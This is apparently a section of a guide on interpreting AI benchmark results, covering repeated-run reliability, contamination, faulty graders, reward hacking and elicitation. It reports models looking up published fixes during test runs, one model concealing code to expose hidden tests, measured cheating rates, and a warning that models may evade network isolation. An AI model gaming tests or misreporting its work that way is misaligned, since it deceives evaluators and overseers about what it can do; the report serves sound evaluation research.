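**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

**chance of success every time = pᵏ**

If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding every time. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

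The 99% supports the claim that the model can solve the task within five attempts. This matters when a test suite can pick out the working answer, or when one success is enough, as it is for someone attacking a computer system. The 8% is the relevant figure for unattended work such as refund decisions, where two customers with the same case should get the same answer, and it shows that the model is too unreliable for that task.

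An at-least-once success rate means little without the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, it has a 99% chance of solving any given task at least once in five attempts and an 8% chance of solving it all five times. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so readers cannot work out these two figures from an average score. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per attempt. If it had the same chance on every task, it would be expected to solve 99% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 10% all five times. The measured estimates were 76.2% and 49.1%, so the model solved about half the tasks every time and about a quarter not at all.

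Rabanser and colleagues measured this consistency for 15 frontier models in the final version of their study. An early version covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 when all five attempts agree and 0.36 when four do. The models' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. By the formula, even an average of 0.87 means roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed outcomes, and 0.55 means roughly half to two-thirds did.

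The early version gave a lower range, 30% to 75%, because an error in the formula scored every task with mixed outcomes as zero. Those older figures can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed.

A high consistency score does not imply ability, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate model in the study solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness each. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that testing at temperature zero may make models look more consistent than they are at settings chosen for accuracy.

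### What one run can support

Repeated agent runs are expensive. The 60,000 attempts in Bjarnason and colleagues' study generated more than 25 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that the cost is a problem for academic groups. An evaluator who can afford only one run can still publish a sound interval. The usual standard error from a single run already covers both parts of the variance, because each task's result depends on which task was chosen and on chance in that attempt. The interval of 55.3% to 68.7% for Model A therefore does not need to be widened for run-to-run noise.

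The same is true of a paired comparison. Wang's rule of thumb for readers without task-by-task results is that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. In the announcement this gives 3.4 points, close to the 3.2 from the full table of results and well below the 4.9 from treating the scores as independent.

An evaluator who can afford more attempts usually learns more from new tasks than from repeats. Model A's score would have a standard error of 1.5 points with one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, against 2.9 points with five attempts at each of 200 tasks. When no more tasks exist, repeating a random quarter of them four more times gives a first estimate of the variation between repeated runs. This doubles the cost, while repeating every task four more times would multiply it by five.

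An evaluator can also borrow an estimate from earlier work on the same benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good systems would differ by up to about 4 points in 95% of comparisons.

One run cannot show whether the model would solve the same tasks again. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers asked NIST to advise against presenting single-run results as proof of reliable capability. With one run of each model, the developer in the announcement could have written:

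> In one run each, Model A solved 124 of 200 coding tasks and Model B solved 114. The 95% interval for Model A's lead is −1.3 to 11.3 percentage points. We did not measure how consistently either model solves the same task across repeated runs.

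## Answers seen in training or found during the test

Repeated runs cannot expose a model that already has the answers, because it will give them every time. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways answers reach a model and sorts them by the remedy each one defeats.

### Five routes to an answer

In four of the five routes, the model gets the information from training. The information may concern the task itself, the material the task is based on, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern of such tasks. In the fifth, the model finds the answer while taking the test.

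| Route | Example | Remedy that closes it | Remedy it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | A web crawl for training data picks up a public benchmark with its answers | Keeping the tasks private, or removing them from the training data | None |
| Its source material | A private genetics test draws on published case reports that are also in the training data | Checking where each task comes from, or writing tasks that combine several sources | Keeping the tasks private |
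| The later outcome | A task asks which gene will prove to cause a disease, and researchers found the gene before training ended | Tasks whose outcome was still unknown when training ended | Checking the sources, which all predate the discovery |
| The familiar pattern | A new word problem follows a template that is common in the training data | Altering names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting how the score changes | Writing new tasks after training ended |
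| Answers acquired during the run | A coding agent finds the published bug fix on the web | Cutting off access to the answers and reviewing transcripts | Every remedy that concerns training |

Keeping a test set private stops models from training on the test itself, but the answers may still be available elsewhere. Suppose a company writes 200 coding tasks from bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, and never publishes the tasks. The fixes were already public, so a model may have learned them from the projects' code and release notes. It may also have practised on many near-identical bugs. If the test allows web access, the model can also look the fixes up.

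Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on what a score is claimed to show. Knowing the Django web framework well is part of being a good Django programmer, but it inflates a score meant to measure skill with unfamiliar code. BrowseComp is meant to test how well models research questions on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of its questions correctly with no web access. Those answers are not evidence of skill at searching.

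Forecasting tests are particularly prone to this problem because models may have seen the outcomes in training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. Keeping only the 94 clean questions out of 208 also changed the ranking of models. Claude Opus dropped from second to ninth, although with so few questions some of the change in ranking is probably noise.

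Researchers who test how well models forecast past events often let them search the web with a date filter, but the search results can still contain the outcomes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that the filtered pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

The routes need clearer boundaries. When two outside coders applied the scheme to published reports, they often disagreed about whether the fifth route was possible in a given test.

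### Searching the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by searching their training data for text that also appears in the benchmark. The filter for GPT-3 looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Outsiders can rarely repeat this search because few developers publish their training data.

Checks for text overlap also miss tasks that are reworded in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They looked for training items that pose the same problem as a benchmark task in different wording, or that contain the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one such item for every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces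 competition problems. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

Their search also found that one Olmo 3 training set contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test tasks in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

Many of the reworded matches are arguably ordinary teaching material. One is a function that flattens a nested list, and a model that learns to flatten lists has learned some programming. To test how far such learning carries over, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the tasks in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, while the score on a related benchmark stayed flat.

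This suggests that the model had learned the pattern of MuSR tasks rather than becoming better at reasoning in general. The flat score is weak evidence for this because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related benchmark to begin with. The main experiments also used a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

### Asking a model what it remembers

Outsiders without access to the training data can try to get a model to recite a benchmark's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a probe. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. That information is in Django's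 release notes, which would be public even if SWE-bench did not exist.

OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5, acting as the questioner, received the task's ID, its description, the original human fix and the hidden tests.
2. It questioned the target model over 15 turns. It could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply.
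3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had produced, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 adapted its next question to what had worked so far.
4. In the strong cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI's researchers reviewed by hand the strong cases that they published.

For one Django task, GPT-5 proposed a "memory game" and gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and a fragment of the description, which said that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the correct file and function. It also wrote the condition that the real fix adds, which stops the login early if the username or the password is missing, even though the fragment didn't mention the password.

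OpenAI calls this output the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. There it would block some valid logins. The example is good evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen the fix, but it does not show that remembering it was enough to pass the task.

The published examples for the other two models differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix when given only a task ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix deletes these lines. Every tested model receives them in its copy of the project, so remembering them gives less of an advantage.

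OpenAI published no count of affected tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a different group of models. Human experts showed the model each bug report piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and checked whether it added details it had not yet received. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

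If a probe gets a model to recite a task, this proves that the model was exposed to it, but does not measure how much the exposure raised the score. Failure to recite the task proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. OpenAI found much less recall on the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

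### Splitting tasks by date

A model cannot have trained on a task that appeared after its training data ended. Evaluators therefore compare its scores on tasks from before and after that date, and often read lower scores on the later tasks as a sign of contamination.

The two groups of tasks may also differ in other ways. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's performance on earlier and later periods and finds a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The study does not treat even the ends of that interval as limits on the effect of contamination, because the periods may differ in difficulty.

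Difficulty and exposure may also be correlated. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that easy tasks are more likely to recur online. It proposes estimating each task's difficulty from models that cannot have seen the benchmark, then comparing groups of equal difficulty. Such models are scarce. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to rule out exposure.

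Whether scores drop on material published after a model's training ended can also depend on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used questions written from dated mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions about the abstracts, models scored 0.7 to 5.3 points lower for papers from after their training ended. On multi-step problems that a language model had written from theorems in the same papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for the later papers. An evaluator who finds no drop therefore cannot conclude that the model never saw the sources.

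### Altering the tasks

Evaluators can avoid comparing old tasks with new ones by changing the old tasks in ways that should not affect a solver who understands them. Chen and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed each project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the relevant code without changing its behavior. The renaming might turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, for example.

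With all four changes, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop was for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.

To check whether the alterations had made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% both with and without the changes. However, this control is limited by the model's small number of successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and losing a quarter of its 19 successes on the newer tasks would mean fewer than five tasks, too few to detect reliably.

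The drop also reflects more than memorized answers. A model that knows Django's structure will find the right file faster even if it hasn't seen the fix, and renaming removes that advantage too.

Testing with altered copies can also understate contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) points out that this kind of audit measures only the gap between scores on the public wording and on a fresh one. If training on a leaked task also helps with the fresh wording, both scores rise and the gap stays small.

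### Answers found during the run

When a model finds an answer during the test, the transcript often shows it. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched old test logs for such cases. Reviewer models read each transcript alongside the reference solution and rated their confidence that the model had cheated. People then checked the successful cases.

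On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did so. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. These cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs. Hamin and Edelman treat the figures as lower bounds because the models that reviewed the logs may have missed some cases. CAISI also found that a configuration file in one Cybench task mistakenly contained the solution.

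Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published much higher figures in June 2026. For Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a model reviewed 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, Opus had found the finished fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's stored version history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

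Cursor then removed the version history and blocked the network, except for approved sources of software packages. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Opus passed about 637 tasks in the first test and had looked up the fix for about 400 of them, or 63%. With the answers blocked, it passed only about 103 fewer, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of the looked-up tasks unaided. Reading the 63% as the share of the score that was false is therefore an easy mistake. Even the 14-point fall may overstate the inflation, since the block also cut off legitimate help such as online documentation.

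Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and the post promotes its own private benchmark. But the post reports a larger fall for Composer, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it less likely that Cursor designed the audit to favor its own product. The exact figures depend on the set-up. Cursor used task files from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history, and models looked for fixes more often when prompted to keep working without stopping.

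Contamination that raised every score equally would leave rankings unchanged, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* finds that changes in order are rare. In Cursor's tests, however, the effect differed between models. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 Max by 2.8 points with open access and trailed by 4.5 points without it.

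Newer Claude models' scores fell more than older ones' when Cursor blocked access to the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, while Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1. Greater skill with tools may explain part of this difference. Training may also encourage models to look up answers, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) suggests. The report says that the official SWE-bench files still contained the real fixes, so a model that trains on these files can earn rewards by looking up the fixes.

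Web access can also expose the answers to question-and-answer tests. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents were more accurate on those questions, but the questions may have been easier.

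Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. Because each question was compared with itself, differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. Over the whole test, this one site accounts for about half a point, which could still decide a close ranking.

The problem can be much larger on older benchmarks that many sites have copied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks. Their main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. On one benchmark, their automatic detector caught 83.3% of the leaks that human reviewers had confirmed and raised no false alarms.

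Some evaluators now close these channels before a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up with no network access and a project history that ends at the date of the bug report. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar measures and warns that stronger models may find other ways around them. A capable model may even break through the network isolation itself.

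A benchmark's creator cannot rule out this kind of contamination for every user, because it depends on which model is tested and what that model can access during the run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report with each published score whether contamination occurred. Evaluators can answer "unknown" on their form, which at least shows that they considered the question but could not answer it.

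### Older and newer tasks in the announcement

Suppose 40 of the 200 tasks in the invented announcement date from before the training of both models ended, and 160 from afterwards.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 older tasks | 36 (90%) | 30 (75%) | 15 points |
| 160 newer tasks | 88 (55%) | 84 (52.5%) | 2.5 points |

Six of the ten tasks in A's lead come from the older fifth of the benchmark. The results would show this pattern if A had learned some of the old fixes in training and B had not.

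The same results could also occur without contamination. Both models did much better on the older tasks, which may be easier or of a different kind. If the older tasks are mostly small repairs in well-known libraries, and A is especially good at those, its lead there is real. The newer tasks may also include many that are too hard for both models, and such tasks cannot show which model is better.

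A's larger lead on the older tasks could also be due to chance. Suppose A alone solved 8 of the older tasks and B alone solved 2, while A alone solved 18 of the newer tasks and B alone solved 14. A's lead is then 12.5 points larger on the older tasks, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −3.8 to 28.8 points, which includes zero.

The developer could narrow down the explanation with further tests:

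- **An older model.** A model whose training ended before any of the 200 tasks appeared could show whether the 40 older ones are easier.
- **Altered copies.** If A's score fell on renamed versions of the older tasks but not on renamed versions of the newer ones, contamination would become more likely.
- **A closed rerun.** Running both models again without web access or later project history, and reading the transcripts, would show whether either had looked up fixes. Newer tasks need this check as much as older ones.

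Until then, the newer tasks give the safer comparison. A leads by 2.5 points on them, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 9.4, so the results do not show that A is better.

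## Broken tasks, faulty graders and shortcuts

A model that has never seen the answers can still get the wrong score, because graders can be faulty. In SWE-bench and similar coding benchmarks, the model has to fix a bug, and the grader is a set of tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed it themselves. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after, and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model can't see the tests and gets credit only if its code passes all of them. Because the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, the tests may reject other correct fixes or accept bad ones.

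### How graders go wrong

Some tests require details missing from the task description. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose and the description doesn't include. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check its work.

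Other tests check features that the task description doesn't mention. One task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs in the same function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail.

Weak tests make the opposite error and pass work that is wrong or incomplete. A task in the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro asks for a way to register on a web forum with an invitation but no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one can pass. Such leniency may be common in automatic grading. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents' performance drops substantially when METR scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

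A faulty test can reject correct code and accept incorrect code on the same task. In the software project Flipt, developers had mistakenly written the operator "is not one of" as a copy of "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but SWE-bench Pro kept tests from before the fix. Those tests expect "false" for the statement that 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the statement is true, so correct code fails and code that repeats the old bug passes.

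Language models used as graders can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and nobody can find their grading rule by reading code, as they can with a test program. On TASTE, for example, the best model matched experts' choices between research proposals only 60% of the time.

A little algebra shows what these errors do to a score. Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones:

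**observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w**

If r and w are the same for two models, subtracting one score from the other gives:

**observed lead = true lead × (1 − r − w)**

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true lead of 5.9 points shrinks to 5.0. A grader whose error rates differ between models can also show a lead where there is none. If models A and B both solve 60% of the tasks, but the grader accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 15% of B's because B's are more persuasive, B appears to lead by 4 points.

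False rejections matter more as models improve. If a model solves 95% of tasks and the grader rejects 5% of its correct answers, the score is about 90%, and nearly half of the apparent failures are grading errors.

### The 59% figure for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to remove such flaws when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

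OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these 82, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the task description. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

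OpenAI found 82 broken tasks among 138 that it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Broken tasks are much more likely than sound ones to cause trouble, so the 59% rate can't be extended to all of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

That figure is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Their tests can't be impossible to pass, because o3 passed them consistently, but some may be too lenient. An audit that starts from a model's failures will find tests that are too strict and mostly overlook those that are too lenient.

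The 59% is still the right figure for interpreting failures. A claim that models cannot solve the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified relies on tasks of which more than half are flawed. If no model could honestly pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

Some models pass tasks whose tests require a name that the task never states. A model can do this by guessing the name, recalling or looking up the original fix, or tampering with the grading. Programming skill helps only with the guess, so a pass on such a task deserves more scrutiny than a failure. For this reason, OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible tasks.

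### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI used a different method for SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways:

- **Agents with a human decision.** AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and examined why models had failed. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
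- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified refers only to the tasks under review, so comparing the two percentages directly makes Pro look like the cleaner benchmark. Known broken tasks make up about 16% of the whole Verified benchmark, a smaller share than in Pro.

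Part of that difference arises because the Pro audit also counted weak tests. The engineers judged these to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without them, the share of broken tasks is about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents'. An independent audit of the whole public set, which counted ambiguous descriptions and overly strict tests, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two audits roughly agree at the upper end of that range.

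These figures imply that the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77% if no model could pass the tasks with strict tests or misleading descriptions. The reported score is 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least about 26 to 36 of these tasks. Reviewers may have called some tasks broken that a model could solve with a good guess. But Cursor's experiment suggests that the model may have looked up the published fixes, because Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored above that range only when it could do so.

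The two reviews also give indirect evidence about models as graders. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the kinds of flaw that the agents reported. But the agents named weak tests as the main problem less than half as often as the engineers did. This suggests that a model grader may miss incomplete work. The comparison does not give an error rate for model graders, because the agents were judging tests rather than answers and a researcher made the final decisions.

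### Reward hacking

Weak tests sometimes pass bad work by accident, but a model can also exploit the weakness, which is called reward hacking. METR (2026) found two clear examples when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. On one task, the model made intermediate submissions with concealed code that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

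Models cheat often enough to affect results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. Cheating rates also differ greatly between models, which makes comparisons unsafe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios include boundary violations such as deleting another team's files, so these rates do not apply directly to a coding benchmark.

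Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it from cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which a model hacked the task in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Evaluators therefore have to look for hacks after the test. METR runs each task six times and uses its staff, language models and a keyword search to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check these runs and decide the scores.

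For GPT-5.4, this review lowered the estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6, a drop that OpenAI cites. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released around the same time. GPT-5.4's estimate was therefore either slightly above that of Opus 4.6 or about half of it, depending on how the hacks were treated.

A few runs can change a time-horizon estimate substantially because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and long tasks are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks that take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing five research-engineering tasks on which the model's successes appeared to be genuine.

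A faulty short task that rejects correct work can also make a model look more capable on long tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached the 50% mark at a longer task length.

### Failure or exclusion

An evaluator who finds a hacked success must decide what to put in its place. METR's standard method counts it as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, METR published three versions:

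| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Each version makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Let s be the share of attempts that succeeded honestly, h the share that were hacked, and q the chance that the model would have solved a hacked task honestly:

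**honest success rate = s + hq**

Counting hacks as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of the hacked attempts honestly (q = 0), and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them (q = 1). Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other attempts, so q = s/(1 − h), where s is the share of all attempts that succeed honestly and h is the share that are hacked. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed honestly, 20 are hacked and 40 fail, the three methods give success rates of 40%, 60% and 50%.

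The evidence on q is mixed. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when stuck, in which case discarding the hacks removes the tasks the model was most likely to fail. Discarding them left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the most informative long tasks. But models also take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved. In Cursor's experiment, counting every looked-up fix as a failure would have given Opus 4.8 Max about 32%, less than half its score in the rerun with the answers blocked. Closing the shortcut and repeating the test replaces the assumption with a measurement, though the model may find another shortcut.

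When a rerun isn't possible, the way a hacked success is scored should depend on the claim. For a claim about how reliably a model delivers working software, it should count as a failure, because it gives the company that wanted the software nothing useful. For a claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, counting it as a failure can be misleading, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. For its safety conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than the 11.3-hour figure, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

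Excluding hacked tasks also makes it harder to compare models. If an evaluator drops the tasks model A hacked from A's score and the tasks model B hacked from B's, the two scores cover different tasks. An evaluator who excludes a task for one model should exclude it for both.

### Broken tasks in the announcement

Suppose reviewers find that 30 of the 200 tasks in the invented announcement have tests that require details the task description doesn't state. Model A passed four of these tasks, and Model B passed one that Model A did not.

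| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks | 124 (62%) | 114 (57%) | 5.0 points |
| Without the 30 broken tasks | 120 of 170 (70.6%) | 113 of 170 (66.5%) | 4.1 points |
| Without the 26 broken tasks that A failed | 124 of 174 (71.3%) | 113 of 174 (64.9%) | 6.3 points |

Removing the 30 broken tasks raises both scores and narrows the gap. Three of the ten tasks in A's lead came from tests that did not measure programming skill properly. On the remaining 170 tasks, A alone solved 22 and B alone solved 15, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.9 to 11.1 points.

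The last row shows what happens if A's developer audits only the tasks that A failed. A's lead grows even though each removal is justified, because every removed task had counted against A, while A keeps its four passes on broken tasks. Reviewers should choose which tasks to audit by a rule that treats both models alike, and preferably judge them without knowing which model passed.

A's four passes also need an explanation. An honest solver would pass four or more of the 30 tasks about one time in 16 if it had a 5% chance of guessing each unstated detail, and about one time in 4,500 if the chance were 1%. The reviewers need to judge how guessable the details were, and read A's four transcripts for signs that it knew the fix, looked it up or interfered with the tests. If they find any, they should check A's other 120 passes in the same way.

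## Weak elicitation and claims that a model cannot do something

A model can fail a sound task with a fair grader and still be able to do it in a different harness or with a larger budget. If S(h, b) is the model's true success rate in harness h with budget b, then:

**what the model can do = highest S(h, b) over all reasonable set-ups ≥ S(h, b) in the set-up tested**

Apart from chance, an honest score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper limit. Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

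### How the set-up changes the result

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes an extreme case in which Meta tested a model's hacking skills without giving it tools or letting it reason step by step, then took the low scores as proof that the model was not dangerous. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's scores were not evidence of that.

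The choice of harness can matter even when every harness provides tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 general-assistant questions in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. One harness used a simple loop of thinking and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 4 to 6 points, which is weak evidence of any effect, because noise alone would produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on these questions Opus depended on it more than the two smaller Claude models did.

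The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software bug cut short. The bug mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses, and counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14. Different tools may also explain part of the gap, since the simple harness had a web browser and the others had a search tool. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. With reasoning on, a separate planning step might add less.

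On long tasks, the harness also has to manage the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. A bare harness may stop when the window is full. A harness with *compaction* replaces the earlier steps with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI found that compaction improved GPT-5.5's performance on its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

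A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts.

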